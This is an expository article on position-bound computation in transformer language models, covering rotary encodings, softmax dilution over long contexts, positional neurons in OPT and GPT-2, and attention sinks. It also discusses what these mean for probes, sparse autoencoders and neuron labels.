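# Position-bound computation in language models and what it means for tracking features

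## How a language model knows where a token is

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Part of the computation behind that prediction depends on the content of the text, and part depends on a token's position and how much text surrounds it. This matters to people who study or monitor a model's internals. When they find a neuron that responds to some topic, or fit a detector for harmful requests, they use texts of a certain length and read the model's internal values at certain positions. Whether the finding holds at other positions and lengths depends a good deal on how position enters the computation.

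### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector for each token, a list that usually contains thousands of numbers, and each layer in turn adds to that vector. Researchers call the vector the residual stream. Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, describe it as a running sum to which every layer contributes its output with the same weight.

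Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens. For every token it computes a query, a key and a value, three vectors that come from multiplying the residual stream by learned matrices. The query of the token at index t meets the key of the token at index s in a dot product, which gives a score a(t,s), also known as a logit. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

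weight(t,s) = e^a(t,s) / (sum of e^a(t,u) over all u ≤ t)

The token then receives the values of the other tokens in proportion to these weights. A layer runs many of these lookups in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own matrices. The sum stops at t because the causal mask lets a token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Text that comes after a token therefore doesn't change that token's vectors.

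The feed-forward part processes each token separately and consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron takes the dot product of the residual stream with one learned vector, passes the result through a nonlinear function, and uses the output to scale a second learned vector, which it adds to the stream. A neuron can respond to a token's position only if an earlier step has added position information to the stream.

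Much of the work on reading and changing the residual stream rests on the idea of a feature, a direction in a model's activations that researchers take to stand for some property of the text, such as being in French. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for such directions without labels. It is a small network that rewrites an activation vector x as a sum,

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where the d's are directions from a large learned dictionary. Training penalises errors in the rewriting and also penalises the use of many directions at once, so only a few of the f's differ from zero on any given token. One entry in the dictionary is a latent. A probe, by contrast, needs labels. It is a small classifier, in the simplest case w·x + b, which researchers train on activations from texts that have a property (harmful intent, say) and texts that lack it. It gives one score per token, and a pooling rule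 such as the mean or the maximum turns those into one score for the text. Steering is an intervention: one adds a direction to x while the model runs, at a chosen strength, to change what the model does.

All of these have parameters that were fitted at some set of positions. Suppose the stream for the same content contains an extra vector p(t) that varies with the position t. The probe's score then shifts by w·p(t), so a threshold that separated harmless from harmful texts at t = 50 may be wrong at t = 50,000. If w is orthogonal to p(t), the score does not change. The definition of a probe or an SAE does not determine which case holds.

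### Four things called position

People use the word "position" for several quantities, all of which appear in a short chat. In this example, the user writes "The train is late. When does the next one leave?" and the assistant answers "At noon." If each word and punctuation mark is one token, these messages have 15 tokens. Four markers bring the total to 19, numbered 0 to 18: one for the beginning of the sequence (the BOS token), one that opens the user's turn, one that closes it, and one that opens the assistant's turn (the assistant header). Real chat formats often use more markers.

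- The *position index* is the number of a token counted from the start of the input. For the word "next" it is 10.
- The *boundary-relative position* is the distance from a landmark in the text, such as the last full stop or line break. "Next" stands four tokens after the full stop that follows "late".
- The *format position* is the place of a token in the chat format. "Next" is inside the user's turn. "At" is the first token of the answer, directly after the assistant header.
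- The *context length* is the number of tokens the model has in its input at a given moment. It is 16 when the model is about to produce "At", and 19 once the answer is complete.

Index and context length are easy to confuse because, for the newest token, the length is always the index plus one. An older token keeps its index as the conversation grows, so "next" stays at index 10 while the context length increases. Adding an unrelated paragraph of 500 tokens to the start of the user's message would raise the index of "next" to 510 and lengthen the context by 500 tokens, but the word would still be four tokens after a full stop and inside the user's turn. Replacing that full stop with "and" would change the word's boundary-relative position but not its index, the context length or the turn it belongs to.

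Of the four, position encodings supply only the index, or differences between indices. The model has to work out from the tokens themselves how far back the last full stop was, or that the answer has just begun. Context length has an effect even without an encoding, because the sum in the softmax has more terms when the context is longer.

### Learned vectors and rotations

*LeRoPE* (2026) notes that the attention operation on its own does not directly carry a signal about position. The dot product of a query and a key is the same wherever the two tokens are. Most models have a positional encoding, but some do without one because the causal mask and other parts of the design already provide some information about order.

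According to *RoSA* (2025), early models added learned absolute position embeddings. GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) has a table of 1,024 position vectors, one per index. The model adds vector 10 to the embedding of whatever token is at index 10, and training adjusts the table along with the other weights. Position is therefore in the residual stream from the bottom layer on, as an additive term. The table has no vector for index 1,024 or beyond, so the model cannot process a text longer than 1,024 tokens without some change to the table.

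Rotary position encoding (RoPE), which most open models now use in some form, adds nothing to the residual stream and acts inside attention. It splits the d numbers of a head's query and key into d/2 pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's index. When a query at index t meets a key at index s, the two rotations partly cancel. What remains for pair i, with i running from 0 to d/2 − 1, is a rotation by

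(t − s) × base^(−2i/d)

where the base is a constant that the developers choose. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, write out the algebra. The score depends on the distance between the tokens, and shifting both by the same amount leaves it unchanged. The first pair turns by one radian per token, so it goes right round in a little over six tokens. Each later pair turns more slowly than the one before.

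In a head of size 128, the slowest pair is i = 63, which turns by base^(−126/128) radians per token. With a base of 10,000, the original default, that is about 0.000115 radians, so the pair takes about 27,000 tokens to make a half turn. With a base of 500,000, the value in Meta's Llama 3, a half turn takes about 1.28 million tokens.

Suppose a head matches a query to a key through this pair alone, and the two point the same way when the tokens are close together. At distance r, the pair contributes its full strength times the cosine of r × base^(−126/128). The contribution falls to zero after a quarter turn and is fully negative after half a turn, where the same content lowers the score by as much as it raised it at close range. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) lists the bases of four open models with heads of size 128, and the distances at which these turns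 occur differ greatly between them.

| Base | Models | Slowest pair turns halfway after | Cosine at 8,192 tokens | Cosine at 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | LLaMA-2-7B | about 27,000 tokens | 0.59 | −0.84 |
| 500,000 | LLaMA-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B | about 1.28 million tokens | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | Qwen2.5-7B | about 2.5 million tokens | 1.00 | 0.99 |

These figures are for plain RoPE. Developers often slow the rotations further when they extend a model to longer texts. One method, position interpolation, divides every frequency by a factor α. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie, 2026) points out that the model then represents a distance r exactly as it used to represent r/α. With α = 4, a distance of 8,000 tokens produces the same rotation that 2,000 tokens did before. Without such an adjustment, RoPE still has a length limit, though a less abrupt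 one than a learned table has. The model will run on an input longer than its training texts, but the slow pairs reach angles that never occurred in training, and performance breaks down, as *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* describes.

Few matches depend on a single pair, because the score is a sum over all of them, 64 in a head of size 128. Whether the sum flips depends on how the head spreads its weight across the pairs. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) calls this flip semantic reversal and defines it for one query and two keys. If D(m) is the first key's score minus the second's at distance m, and D(0) is positive, a reversal happens at any distance where D(m) is negative. In the paper's example, for the query "country", "France" scores higher than "chair" at distance zero but lower at some other distance, even though the content vectors are unchanged. Fast pairs are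 the main cause. Over 32,768 tokens with base 500,000, the fastest pair makes more than 5,215 full turns and the slowest about a hundredth of one, so the fast pairs add something close to random noise to the comparison while the slow pairs' contribution barely changes.

Researchers dispute how bad this gets. Du, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably*, prove that the chance of a reversal approaches one half as the context grows. They also prove that raising the base makes a head better at telling tokens apart but worse at telling positions apart. Wu, Du and Peng, two of whom also worked on that proof, found that they could improve accuracy by weakening or strengthening the fast pairs in selected heads, depending on the task. Accuracy rose by up to 20 percentage points on Qwen3-8B and 25 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Those are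 the best results from a search over several settings, so a user who had to pick the setting in advance should expect smaller gains. They also calculated their reversal scores by holding a query and its keys fixed and varying only the distance, whereas in a running model the vectors may also differ from one position to another.

### Which frequencies carry position and which carry meaning

Barbero and colleagues measured the average size of each pair in the queries and keys of Google's Gemma 7B. The slow pairs account for most of the size, but a few heads rely on the fast ones. Two of these heads, both in the first layer, ignore content. One attends from each token to itself, and the other attends from each token to the one before. They prove that a head without any position encoding cannot produce such patterns. They think the slow pairs carry meaning, because these pairs hardly turn over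 ordinary distances. They add that this stops working in long enough texts, and prove that a head with a single rotating pair will eventually fail to single out its target as the text gets longer.

Their remedy, p-RoPE, rotates only a fraction p of the pairs and leaves the slowest ones unrotated. In 2-billion-parameter models trained from scratch on 8,000-token texts, keeping 75% of the rotations gave a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 4.44 on the Wiki dataset, against 4.46 for full RoPE and 4.86 for no positional encoding. Keeping only 25% gave 4.53. The gain at 75% is slight, but Google DeepMind adopted the design. Its *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives p = 0.25 for the layers that attend to the whole text, while the layers that attend only to a nearby window keep full RoPE with a base of 10,000.

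Sizes show which pairs a head could use, but not how it behaves. Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) tested behaviour in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*. They gave models a list of 256 people and their favourite colours, followed by a question about one person. They then swapped two blocks of the text and compared the attention each place received before and after. A head behaves positionally if its attention stays at the old place, and symbolically if its attention follows the moved content. They prove that a head can score high on both only by spreading its attention almost evenly. In Gemma 2, and in models from the Qwen 2 and Llama 3 families, symbolic behaviour was associated with slow pairs and positional behaviour with moderately fast ones. The fastest pairs often scored high on both, which means they didn't single out any position or content.

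Bayram adds causal evidence. Some heads copy a fact from far back in the text. Switching off the 87 found in OLMo-2-7B lowered the model's accuracy at recalling a hidden passphrase from 1.00 to 0.00. Zeroing only the 32 slow dimensions out of 128 in each of those heads lowered accuracy to 0.18. Zeroing 32 random dimensions instead left it at 0.98, and zeroing the slow dimensions of other heads in the same layers had no effect.

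Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie dispute the conclusion that slow pairs are about meaning, because a slow pair still changes the score gradually with distance. In their account, each pair can put distances in order up to half a turn, after which larger distances start to look like smaller ones. Training picks the fastest pairs whose half turn still covers the distances that matter in the data, so if dependencies reach W tokens back, the best frequency is π/W. They tested this by training a two-layer network on artificial sequences made of blocks, where the block length B set how far information persisted. As they varied B from 32 to 2,048, the frequency the network came to use was approximately 3.02/B, close to the predicted π/B. The result is hard to reconcile with a fixed division of labour in which slow pairs handle meaning, although a two-layer network trained on synthetic data is very different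 from a chatbot.

Bayram's experiment is consistent with both readings, because a head that fetches a distant fact would work less well without its slow pairs whether they carried content or coarse distance. On either reading, a head that responds only to content in tests at 2,000 tokens may do so because its pairs have barely turned at that range, and the tests don't show how it would behave at 200,000.

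An account of one model does not automatically apply to another. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) compares models that use RoPE uniformly with newer ones that vary it from layer to layer. Gemma 3 uses a RoPE base of 10,000 in its local layers and 1 million in its global ones, while Cohere's Command R7B has no positional encoding in its global layers. In three small models trained alike except for their use of RoPE, removing it from the global layers roughly halved how much the model relied on position, relative to content, when looking up an item in a list.

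### Why longer texts dilute attention

Rotation encodes the distance between tokens. Context length has a separate effect, which would remain even without rotation. Softmax weights sum to one, and Lee (2025) observes in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* that softmax never gives any token a weight of exactly zero, however long the sequence. Each added token therefore takes a little weight from the rest.

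Let one token matter, and let its logit exceed those of n other tokens, all equal, by a gap g. Its share of the attention is

e^g / (e^g + n)

With g = 7, e^g is about 1,097. At n = 1,000 the token gets about 52% of the attention. At n = 100,000 it gets about 1%, although neither its content nor its match with the query has changed. Whatever it passes on to the reading token arrives nearly fifty times weaker, and a neuron or probe further up that needs a certain strength to respond may stay silent. To hold the share at a level p, the gap has to be

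g = ln n + ln(p / (1 − p))

so it must grow with the logarithm of n. Keeping 52% at 100,000 tokens takes a gap of about 11.6, and every further tenfold lengthening costs another 2.3.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) and *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) both derive this logarithmic requirement, the second for several relevant tokens at once. A model cannot keep meeting it as the text gets longer. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that the logits of a transformer with a finite vocabulary stay within fixed bounds, so each token's weight must eventually shrink towards zero in every head that attends to the whole text.

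Treating the competitors as equal is a simplification. In real heads, the first token often takes a large share of the attention whatever it is (an attention sink), and the remaining logits vary. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) shows that the right correction for length depends on how many competitors score close to the top, and can grow more slowly or faster than log n. Keeping attention on the relevant passage is therefore harder than the formula suggests when the text is full of near-duplicates of it, and may be easier when the rest of the text is plainly unrelated. The dilution also stops wherever a layer attends only to a window. In Gemma 3's local layers, which have a window of 1,024 tokens, the token in the example would keep about half of the attention for as long as it stayed in the window.

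*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) traces retrieval failures in very large document collections to the spreading out of softmax weights. One remedy it tries is to multiply the logits by a factor that grows with log n.

### Testing whether a finding is position-bound

A neuron, feature, circuit or detector is *position-bound* if its behaviour changes with position or context length when the relevant content stays the same. Let M(c, p) be a measurement on content c at placement p, such as a neuron's activation, a latent's strength, a probe's score, or the accuracy a model loses when one disables a circuit. A placement fixes all four positions. The component is position-bound if there are two placements, p and p′, for which M(c, p) and M(c, p′) differ by more than M varies when one swaps the surrounding text for other unrelated text of the same length. It helps to say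 which of the four senses of position applies and over what range. Being position-bound is not necessarily a fault, since a feature that counts the tokens since the last line break should change with that distance.

The basic test moves the same content to another position or adds unrelated text around it. Bayram's recall task does both. It hides a sentence containing a random five-character passphrase in text from old books, and the model must then recall the passphrase. The sentence is placed at five depths, from 10% to 90% of the way through, in texts of 1,024 to 8,192 tokens. Urrutia and colleagues' block swap tests single attention heads by moving content.

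The effect of padding depends on where it is added. Padding before the content raises the content's index and the context length, but does not change the distances within the content or from the content to the question. Padding between the content and the question increases the distance between them without changing the content's index. Padding at the very end cannot change the activations on the content, because of the causal mask, though it can change what later tokens retrieve. One can also renumber the tokens without adding any. This changes the input in a model with a learned table of position embeddings. In a model whose only position encoding is RoPE, shifting every index by the same amount does not change the attention scores, so if padding at the front alters a result, the cause is the added tokens rather than the higher index.

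Padding is never quite neutral. A filler text about chemistry may set off a probe for dangerous chemistry, so it helps to use several different fillers. It is harder to tell whether a falling score means that the detector misses something the model still represents, or that the model itself no longer picks it up. Checking the model's answers at the same placements helps to separate these cases. A test that finds no change covers only the range it tried. At 8,192 tokens, for example, the slowest rotary pair in a head of size 128 with base 500,000 has turned by little more than one degree.

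## Neurons that fire only at certain positions

The simplest position-bound component is a neuron that responds to a token's position regardless of what the token is. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for such neurons in OPT, a family of models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters that Meta released in 2022. Two design choices make OPT easy to study. It adds a position vector to each token's embedding, as GPT-2 does, so even first-layer neurons have access to the position index. Its neurons also use the ReLU function, which turns every negative input into exactly zero, so a neuron can be counted as off when its output is zero and on otherwise.

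While counting "dead" neurons, which never fired across a text sample of more than 20 million tokens, Voita and colleagues noticed other neurons that fired only at the first few positions of a text, whatever it was about. This observation led them to search for neurons that respond to position.

### How the search worked

They ran the models on texts of 2,048 tokens from Wikipedia, a collection of mathematics problems and a collection of computer code. For each neuron they recorded f(p), the share of texts in which it was on at position p, and f, the average of f(p) over all positions. The neuron's score is the mutual information between its on/off state and the position:

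I = (1/T) × sum over p of [ f(p) ln( f(p) / f ) + (1 − f(p)) ln( (1 − f(p)) / (1 − f) ) ]

T is 2,048, and a term multiplied by zero counts as zero. The score measures how much knowing the position reduces uncertainty about whether the neuron is on. It is 0 for a neuron that fires equally often at every position and cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69. Voita and colleagues called a neuron positional if it scored above 0.05. They don't give the base of their logarithm, so the examples here use natural logarithms.

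Three invented neurons show what this cut-off catches.

- A neuron is on at exactly half of the positions, the same ones in every text. Here f = 0.5, and every position contributes ln(1/0.5), so the score is 0.69, the maximum.
- A neuron is on 60% of the time in the first half of the text and 40% of the time in the second. Every position contributes 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5), which is 0.109 − 0.089, or about 0.02. It fails. The rates would have to be roughly 66% and 34% for it to pass.
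- A neuron is always on at the first three positions and never afterwards. Here f = 3/2,048. The first three positions contribute ln(2,048/3), about 6.53, each, and the other 2,045 contribute about 0.0015 each. Averaged over 2,048 positions, that gives about 0.011.

The last neuron also fails, even though position completely determines its state and it is the kind of neuron that prompted the search. Using base-2 logarithms would only raise its score to 0.016. A neuron that fires only at the start of a text has to stay on for the first 18 positions to score above 0.05.

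The score can never exceed the entropy of the neuron's on/off state, which is small for a neuron that is nearly always off. Any neuron that fires on less than about 0.9% of tokens therefore fails the criterion. This matters for neurons that respond to content, because they often fire rarely. Suppose the word "court" makes up one token in a thousand, and a neuron fires on it only in the first half of the text. The neuron is plainly position-bound, since the same word at position 1,500 no longer triggers it, yet it scores about 0.0003. Computed only on occurrences of "court", the score would be 0.69. The criterion finds neurons that position drives whatever the text contains, but it gives almost no information about whether a neuron for a particular word or topic works throughout the text.

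### The patterns in OPT

Voita and colleagues sorted the neurons that passed by the shape of f(p).

| Pattern | Firing rate along the text | In the OPT models |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillatory | Rises and falls repeatedly. In strong cases the neuron is on throughout certain ranges and off throughout the others | The most common type below 6.7 billion parameters, absent in larger models |
| Both extremes | Reaches 0 in one stretch and 1 in another, without oscillating. Most often the neuron is on only before or only after some position | Disappears between 13 and 66 billion parameters |
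| One extreme | Reaches 0 or 1 in some stretch, but never both | Gains importance between 13 and 66 billion parameters |
| Other | Depends strongly on position but never stays at 0 or 1 | Usually has lower scores than the other types |

In the strong cases, the curves were the same for encyclopedia articles, mathematics and code. This comparison matters because texts from one source tend to begin alike, so a neuron that responds to titles could be mistaken for one that responds to early positions.

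Some of these neurons complement each other. In the second layer of the 125-million-parameter model, ten strongly oscillatory neurons have nearly the same pattern, each shifted by a different amount. The shifts are spaced so that together the neurons cover all the positions and none is redundant. An example with two neurons shows why shifted copies are useful. If neuron A is repeatedly on for 100 positions and then off for 100, and neuron B does the same 50 positions later, each cycle of 200 positions has four stretches of 50, in which only A is on, then both, then only B, then neither. The pair can't distinguish one cycle from the next, but neurons that switch once, say at position 1,000, can help distinguish them. Voita and colleagues conclude that the small models can derive a token's absolute position rather accurately.

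The larger models seem to do this less. They all have absolute position vectors, but they have no oscillatory neurons, only broader patterns. Voita and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger models abstract away from absolute position. Part of the decline may come from the measure, because neurons in the larger models fire less often, and a neuron that seldom fires is less likely to reach a fixed cut-off. A large model could also spread information about position over many neurons that each depend on it only weakly. Rare firing can't explain why the oscillatory neurons vanished, though, because a neuron that is on for about half of the positions would score near the maximum at any model size.

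### Position without a position encoding

Voita and colleagues also trained two new models with 125 million parameters, one with position vectors and one without. The model without them still developed many strongly positional neurons, but none were oscillatory. Their patterns were broader, such as being on only before or only after a certain position. Training time may partly explain the difference. The model with position vectors had no oscillatory neurons after 50,000 or 150,000 training batches but had them after 300,000, when both runs ended, so the other model might have developed them with more training.

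The causal mask makes this possible. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) proves that one attention head and the feed-forward part of the first layer are enough to recover the position. The construction has four steps.

1. Every token's embedding has a 1 in its first entry. The second entry is 1 for the BOS token and 0 for all other tokens. The third is 0 for all tokens.
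2. The head computes its keys from the first entry only, so all keys are identical. The query then matches every token equally well, and the softmax gives each of the t tokens up to and including the current one a weight of 1/t.
3. The head takes its values from the second entry, so only the BOS token contributes anything. The weighted sum is 1/t, and the head writes it into the third entry of the residual stream.
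4. The feed-forward part turns 1/t into whatever function of t the later layers need.

Here t is the token's index plus one.

The 1/t signal distinguishes neighboring positions well early in a text and poorly later. It drops by about 0.009 between the 10th and 11th tokens, but by only about a millionth between the 1,000th and 1,001st. Its shape may also explain which neurons Voita and colleagues found in the model without position vectors. A ReLU neuron with input 100/t − 1 is on for the first 99 tokens and off after that. Because 1/t only falls, a neuron whose only input is 1/t can switch once but can't oscillate. A table of position vectors does allow oscillation, since each position has its own vector. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) also describes the 1/t signal as weaker than the signal from absolute encodings.

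The proof shows that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them. When Kazemnejad and colleagues compared trained models, the attention patterns of the model without an encoding were closest to those of a model with a relative encoding and least like those of models with absolute or rotary ones. Position information can also arise in other ways. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, found strong position information even in an untrained model with random weights. This information comes from averaging. If a head spreads its attention evenly over t unrelated value vectors, the variance of the result is about 1/t of the variance of one vector, so outputs vary less at later positions. The effect doesn't require a BOS token, and Chi and colleagues found that it persists in a fully trained model.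 *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) points to another source, the similarity between the vectors of nearby tokens.

Models can learn position without a position encoding. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on texts of 1,024 tokens. The model without an encoding reached a perplexity of 13.10, against 13.05 for the model with learned position vectors. They also fitted a small network to each layer to predict a token's position from its vector. For the model without an encoding, the predictions were no better than chance at the first layer, but became informative within four layers and were about as accurate by the middle of the model as those for the model with position vectors. The predictions were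 more accurate near the start of a text than further on, as one would expect from a signal like 1/t.

The effect disappears without the causal mask. Haviv and colleagues trained a masked language model, in which every token can draw on the text to both sides, and it reached a perplexity of 147 without a position encoding and about 4 with one. Rotary encoding (RoPE) doesn't supply absolute position in such models either. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) fitted probes to a two-sided model with RoPE, and they explained only 6% to 32% of the variance in token position, depending on the layer. With absolute position vectors, probes explained 99% in the early layers.

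### GPT-2 and models that use RoPE

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found positional neurons in another family of models. They mainly wanted to know whether separate training runs produce the same neurons. They took five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights, and compared each neuron's activations over 100 million tokens with those of its closest match in the other models. Only 1 to 5% of neurons matched closely enough to meet their standard. Some of these were positional neurons, which showed a variety of patterns and were mostly in the first three layers. GPT-2 neurons' activations are seldom exactly zero, so Gurnee and colleagues computed the mutual information between activation and position instead of counting neurons as on or off.

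These neurons recur across training runs, so they are unlikely to be an accident of one model. Gurnee and colleagues matched neurons across runs using texts of 512 tokens, half of GPT-2's maximum, so their results don't show whether the matched neurons also agree at positions 512 to 1,023. It is less clear why these neurons exist, and Gurnee and colleagues remark that GPT-2's table of position vectors could have learned to supply the same outputs directly. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that disabling neurons that recur across runs makes predictions clearly worse, and that disabling those in the first layer has a disproportionately large effect on the output. This result covers recurring neurons of every kind, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the positional ones.

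There is little published work on positional neurons in models that use RoPE. Gurnee and colleagues included one RoPE model, Pythia-160M, in their matching experiment, but they describe position neurons only for GPT-2. The closest evidence from 2026 concerns attention. Although RoPE encodes only distances, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, found traces of absolute position in the attention of Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. They gave each distance its own free parameter, then measured how much more of the variation absolute position explained. It explained a further 25 to 31% for queries at the first five positions, depending on the model, about 3% for positions 12 to 24, and less than 2% after that. The effect comes partly from the growing softmax sum under the causal mask and partly from the residual stream.

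The residual stream of a RoPE model therefore does contain positional information that a neuron could detect. In *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) isolated this information by running 32,000 texts through small models and averaging the vectors at each position, which largely cancelled out the content and left a positional vector. After the first layer, only about the first four positions had distinctive positional vectors. By the seventh, distinctive vectors were spread evenly over all positions. The vectors at later positions depend on the first few tokens. When Dong and colleagues removed what distinguished the first four tokens' positional vectors from the average in the RoPE model, the positional vectors beyond position 256 had a cosine similarity of only 0.17 with the originals, and perplexity rose from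 6 to over 1,000. Doing the same to the remaining tokens up to position 256 left the similarity at 0.99. *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) examines individual entries of the residual stream rather than whole vectors. It identifies entries that are strongly related to position and rescales them to make a model less sensitive to where key information appears.

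RoPE models probably have some positional neurons, but it is hard to say how many or what kind. When Ruscio and colleagues removed the one direction that best predicts position from a Llama model, the traces in attention shrank by only 3%. This suggests that position is spread over many directions and that single neurons that cleanly encode it may be rare. If absolute position is most visible in the first two dozen tokens, many positional neurons would fire only at the very start of a text. The 0.05 criterion on 2,048-token texts would miss most of these, so repeating the OPT study on a Llama model could find almost none even if they were common.

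### What this does to labels

Positional neurons fire according to a token's position rather than patterns in the text, and their outputs don't seem to correspond to a meaningful set of next tokens. Voita and colleagues argue that the widespread view of feed-forward layers as a kind of memory therefore doesn't hold in general. In that view, each neuron matches a pattern in the text and promotes certain next tokens. This fits how researchers often label a neuron, which is to collect the passages on which it fires most strongly and describe what they have in common.

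The passages that most activate such a neuron can easily lead to a false label. Suppose a neuron fires only at the first twenty positions. If the sample consists of whole code files, its top passages will be full of licence notices and import statements, and someone might reasonably label it a neuron for licence notices. The label would hold up on new files from the same source, since they begin the same way, but the neuron would not fire on a licence notice in the middle of a file. If the sample consists of random excerpts instead, the top passages have no content in common, and the neuron looks uninterpretable although its rule is very simple.

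The label for a neuron that responds to content can be correct but incomplete. Every top passage for the "court" neuron would contain the word, but the passages wouldn't show that they all came from the first half of a text. The problem is subtler in models whose neurons vary smoothly with position. If a neuron's input is the sum of a content part and a position part, its strongest activations come disproportionately from positions where the position part is largest. The top twenty passages then show mainly how the neuron behaves at those positions, and elsewhere it may respond more weakly or to a narrower range of content.

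Neither Voita and colleagues nor Gurnee and colleagues measured how many existing labels have this problem, but it is easy to check for. One can store the position index with each passage, plot the firing rate against position for several kinds of text, and insert the top passages at other positions to see whether the neuron still fires. For a neuron with a content label, the plot should include only the tokens that the label covers, because the criterion missed the "court" neuron by averaging over all tokens. The same checks work for SAE latents, some of which also track position.

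## The first token as an attention sink

Positional neurons mostly respond to broad stretches of a text. The first position is a more extreme case of position-bound computation. In most language models, whichever token comes first becomes an attention sink. Later tokens attend to it heavily even when it is irrelevant to them, and its vector ends up unlike nearly all others.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues found in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) that the first token of a 15-billion-parameter model's input received 46.7% of the attention on average across all layers, and 83% in layer 21. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel found a similar pattern in the smallest GPT-2 model in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026). In 40-token texts, tokens in the second half gave the first position 56% of their attention, averaged over most layers, compared with about 3% if attention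 were split evenly.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, measured attention to the BOS token in Meta's Llama 3.1 models. In the 8-billion-parameter model, 46% of heads gave this token at least 80% of their attention on average. The proportion was 73% at 70 billion parameters and 78% at 405 billion.

### How the sink forms

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces the process in Llama and Qwen models. The process begins with the causal mask, which lets the first token attend only to itself. Every head therefore puts all of that token's attention weight on its own value vector, so the attention part of a layer only multiplies the token's vector by a fixed matrix. This matrix is the same in every prompt, whereas the result of attention at later positions depends on the surrounding text. In trained models,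 the matrix pushes almost any first token towards one direction, s.

The feed-forward part of an early layer then amplifies that direction. For a few entries of the residual stream, its output is approximately

λ × (s · h)²

where h is the token's vector and λ is a very large number. Most tokens have almost no component along s, so they get almost nothing. The first token gets values hundreds or thousands of times larger than usual, which researchers call massive activations. In Qwen3-8B this happens in the seventh of 36 layers. Later layers add far smaller amounts to the same entries, so the large values persist until the last layers add values of the opposite sign and cancel them.

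Before each attention and feed-forward step, the model rescales every token's vector to a standard length. If a vector has 4,096 entries, one of them 1,000 and the rest around 1 in size, its length is about 1,002. The usual method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its length and multiplies it by 64, the square root of 4,096. (It also applies learned scaling factors, which this example ignores.) The large entry becomes about 64. The others, which still carry the token's content, shrink to about 0.06, roughly a sixteenth of their size in an ordinary token. Two different words in first position would then have a cosine similarity of about 0.996.

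Because keys are computed from the rescaled vectors, the first token has nearly the same key in every prompt. Many heads learn queries that match this key better than they match the keys of ordinary tokens, so these heads attend to the first token by default. A head needs enough dimensions to separate the first token's key from ordinary keys. When Sun and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters, 46% of heads were sink heads at the usual head dimension of 128, but only 4% were at a head dimension of 8.

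All this attention has little effect on the output because the first token's value vector is very short. Let w₀ be the weight on the first token. If its value is close to zero, then, as *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) works out,

output ≈ (1 − w₀) × (weighted average of the other tokens' values)

The factor 1 − w₀ scales the head's output, so with 90% of the attention on the first token, the output is a tenth of what it would otherwise be. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and to the BOS token otherwise. Of the value vectors they compared in this head, the apostrophe's was the longest and the BOS token's was the shortest.

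Almost any token develops massive activations when it comes first. Sun and colleagues placed every token in the vocabulary at the start of a text, and more than 98% of them developed massive activations in each of the seven models tested. The same tokens rarely did so later in a text. These activations are therefore almost entirely position-bound by the definition used for neurons and detectors.

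### One layer, and a different circuit in GPT-2

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, trace massive activations to a single layer in each model they examined. In Qwen3-4B it is layer 7. Before that, the first token's vector is about as long as the others. In layer 7, the rescaling step before the feed-forward part makes the first token's vector longer than the others, because it is concentrated on entries with large learned scaling factors. The feed-forward part then produces most of the amplification, and sinks appear in the next layer. Qwen3-4B has no BOS token, so the first token is whatever the prompt begins with, yet after layer 7 its vector points in nearly the same direction for every prompt. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, Sun and colleagues found that the large values build up over two layers.

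GPT-2 produces its sink differently, using a learned bias b, a constant vector that the model adds to every query in a head. Each attention score therefore includes the term b · k, where k is the key of the token being read. This term is the same whichever token is reading, but Ran-Milo and colleagues found that it is far larger when the token being read is in the first position. The first layer's feed-forward network turns the position vector for index 0 into a signal with three very large entries, and the key weights align those entries with b. The researchers tested this explanation by altering one part of the mechanism at a time on 300 samples of prose, mathematics and code.

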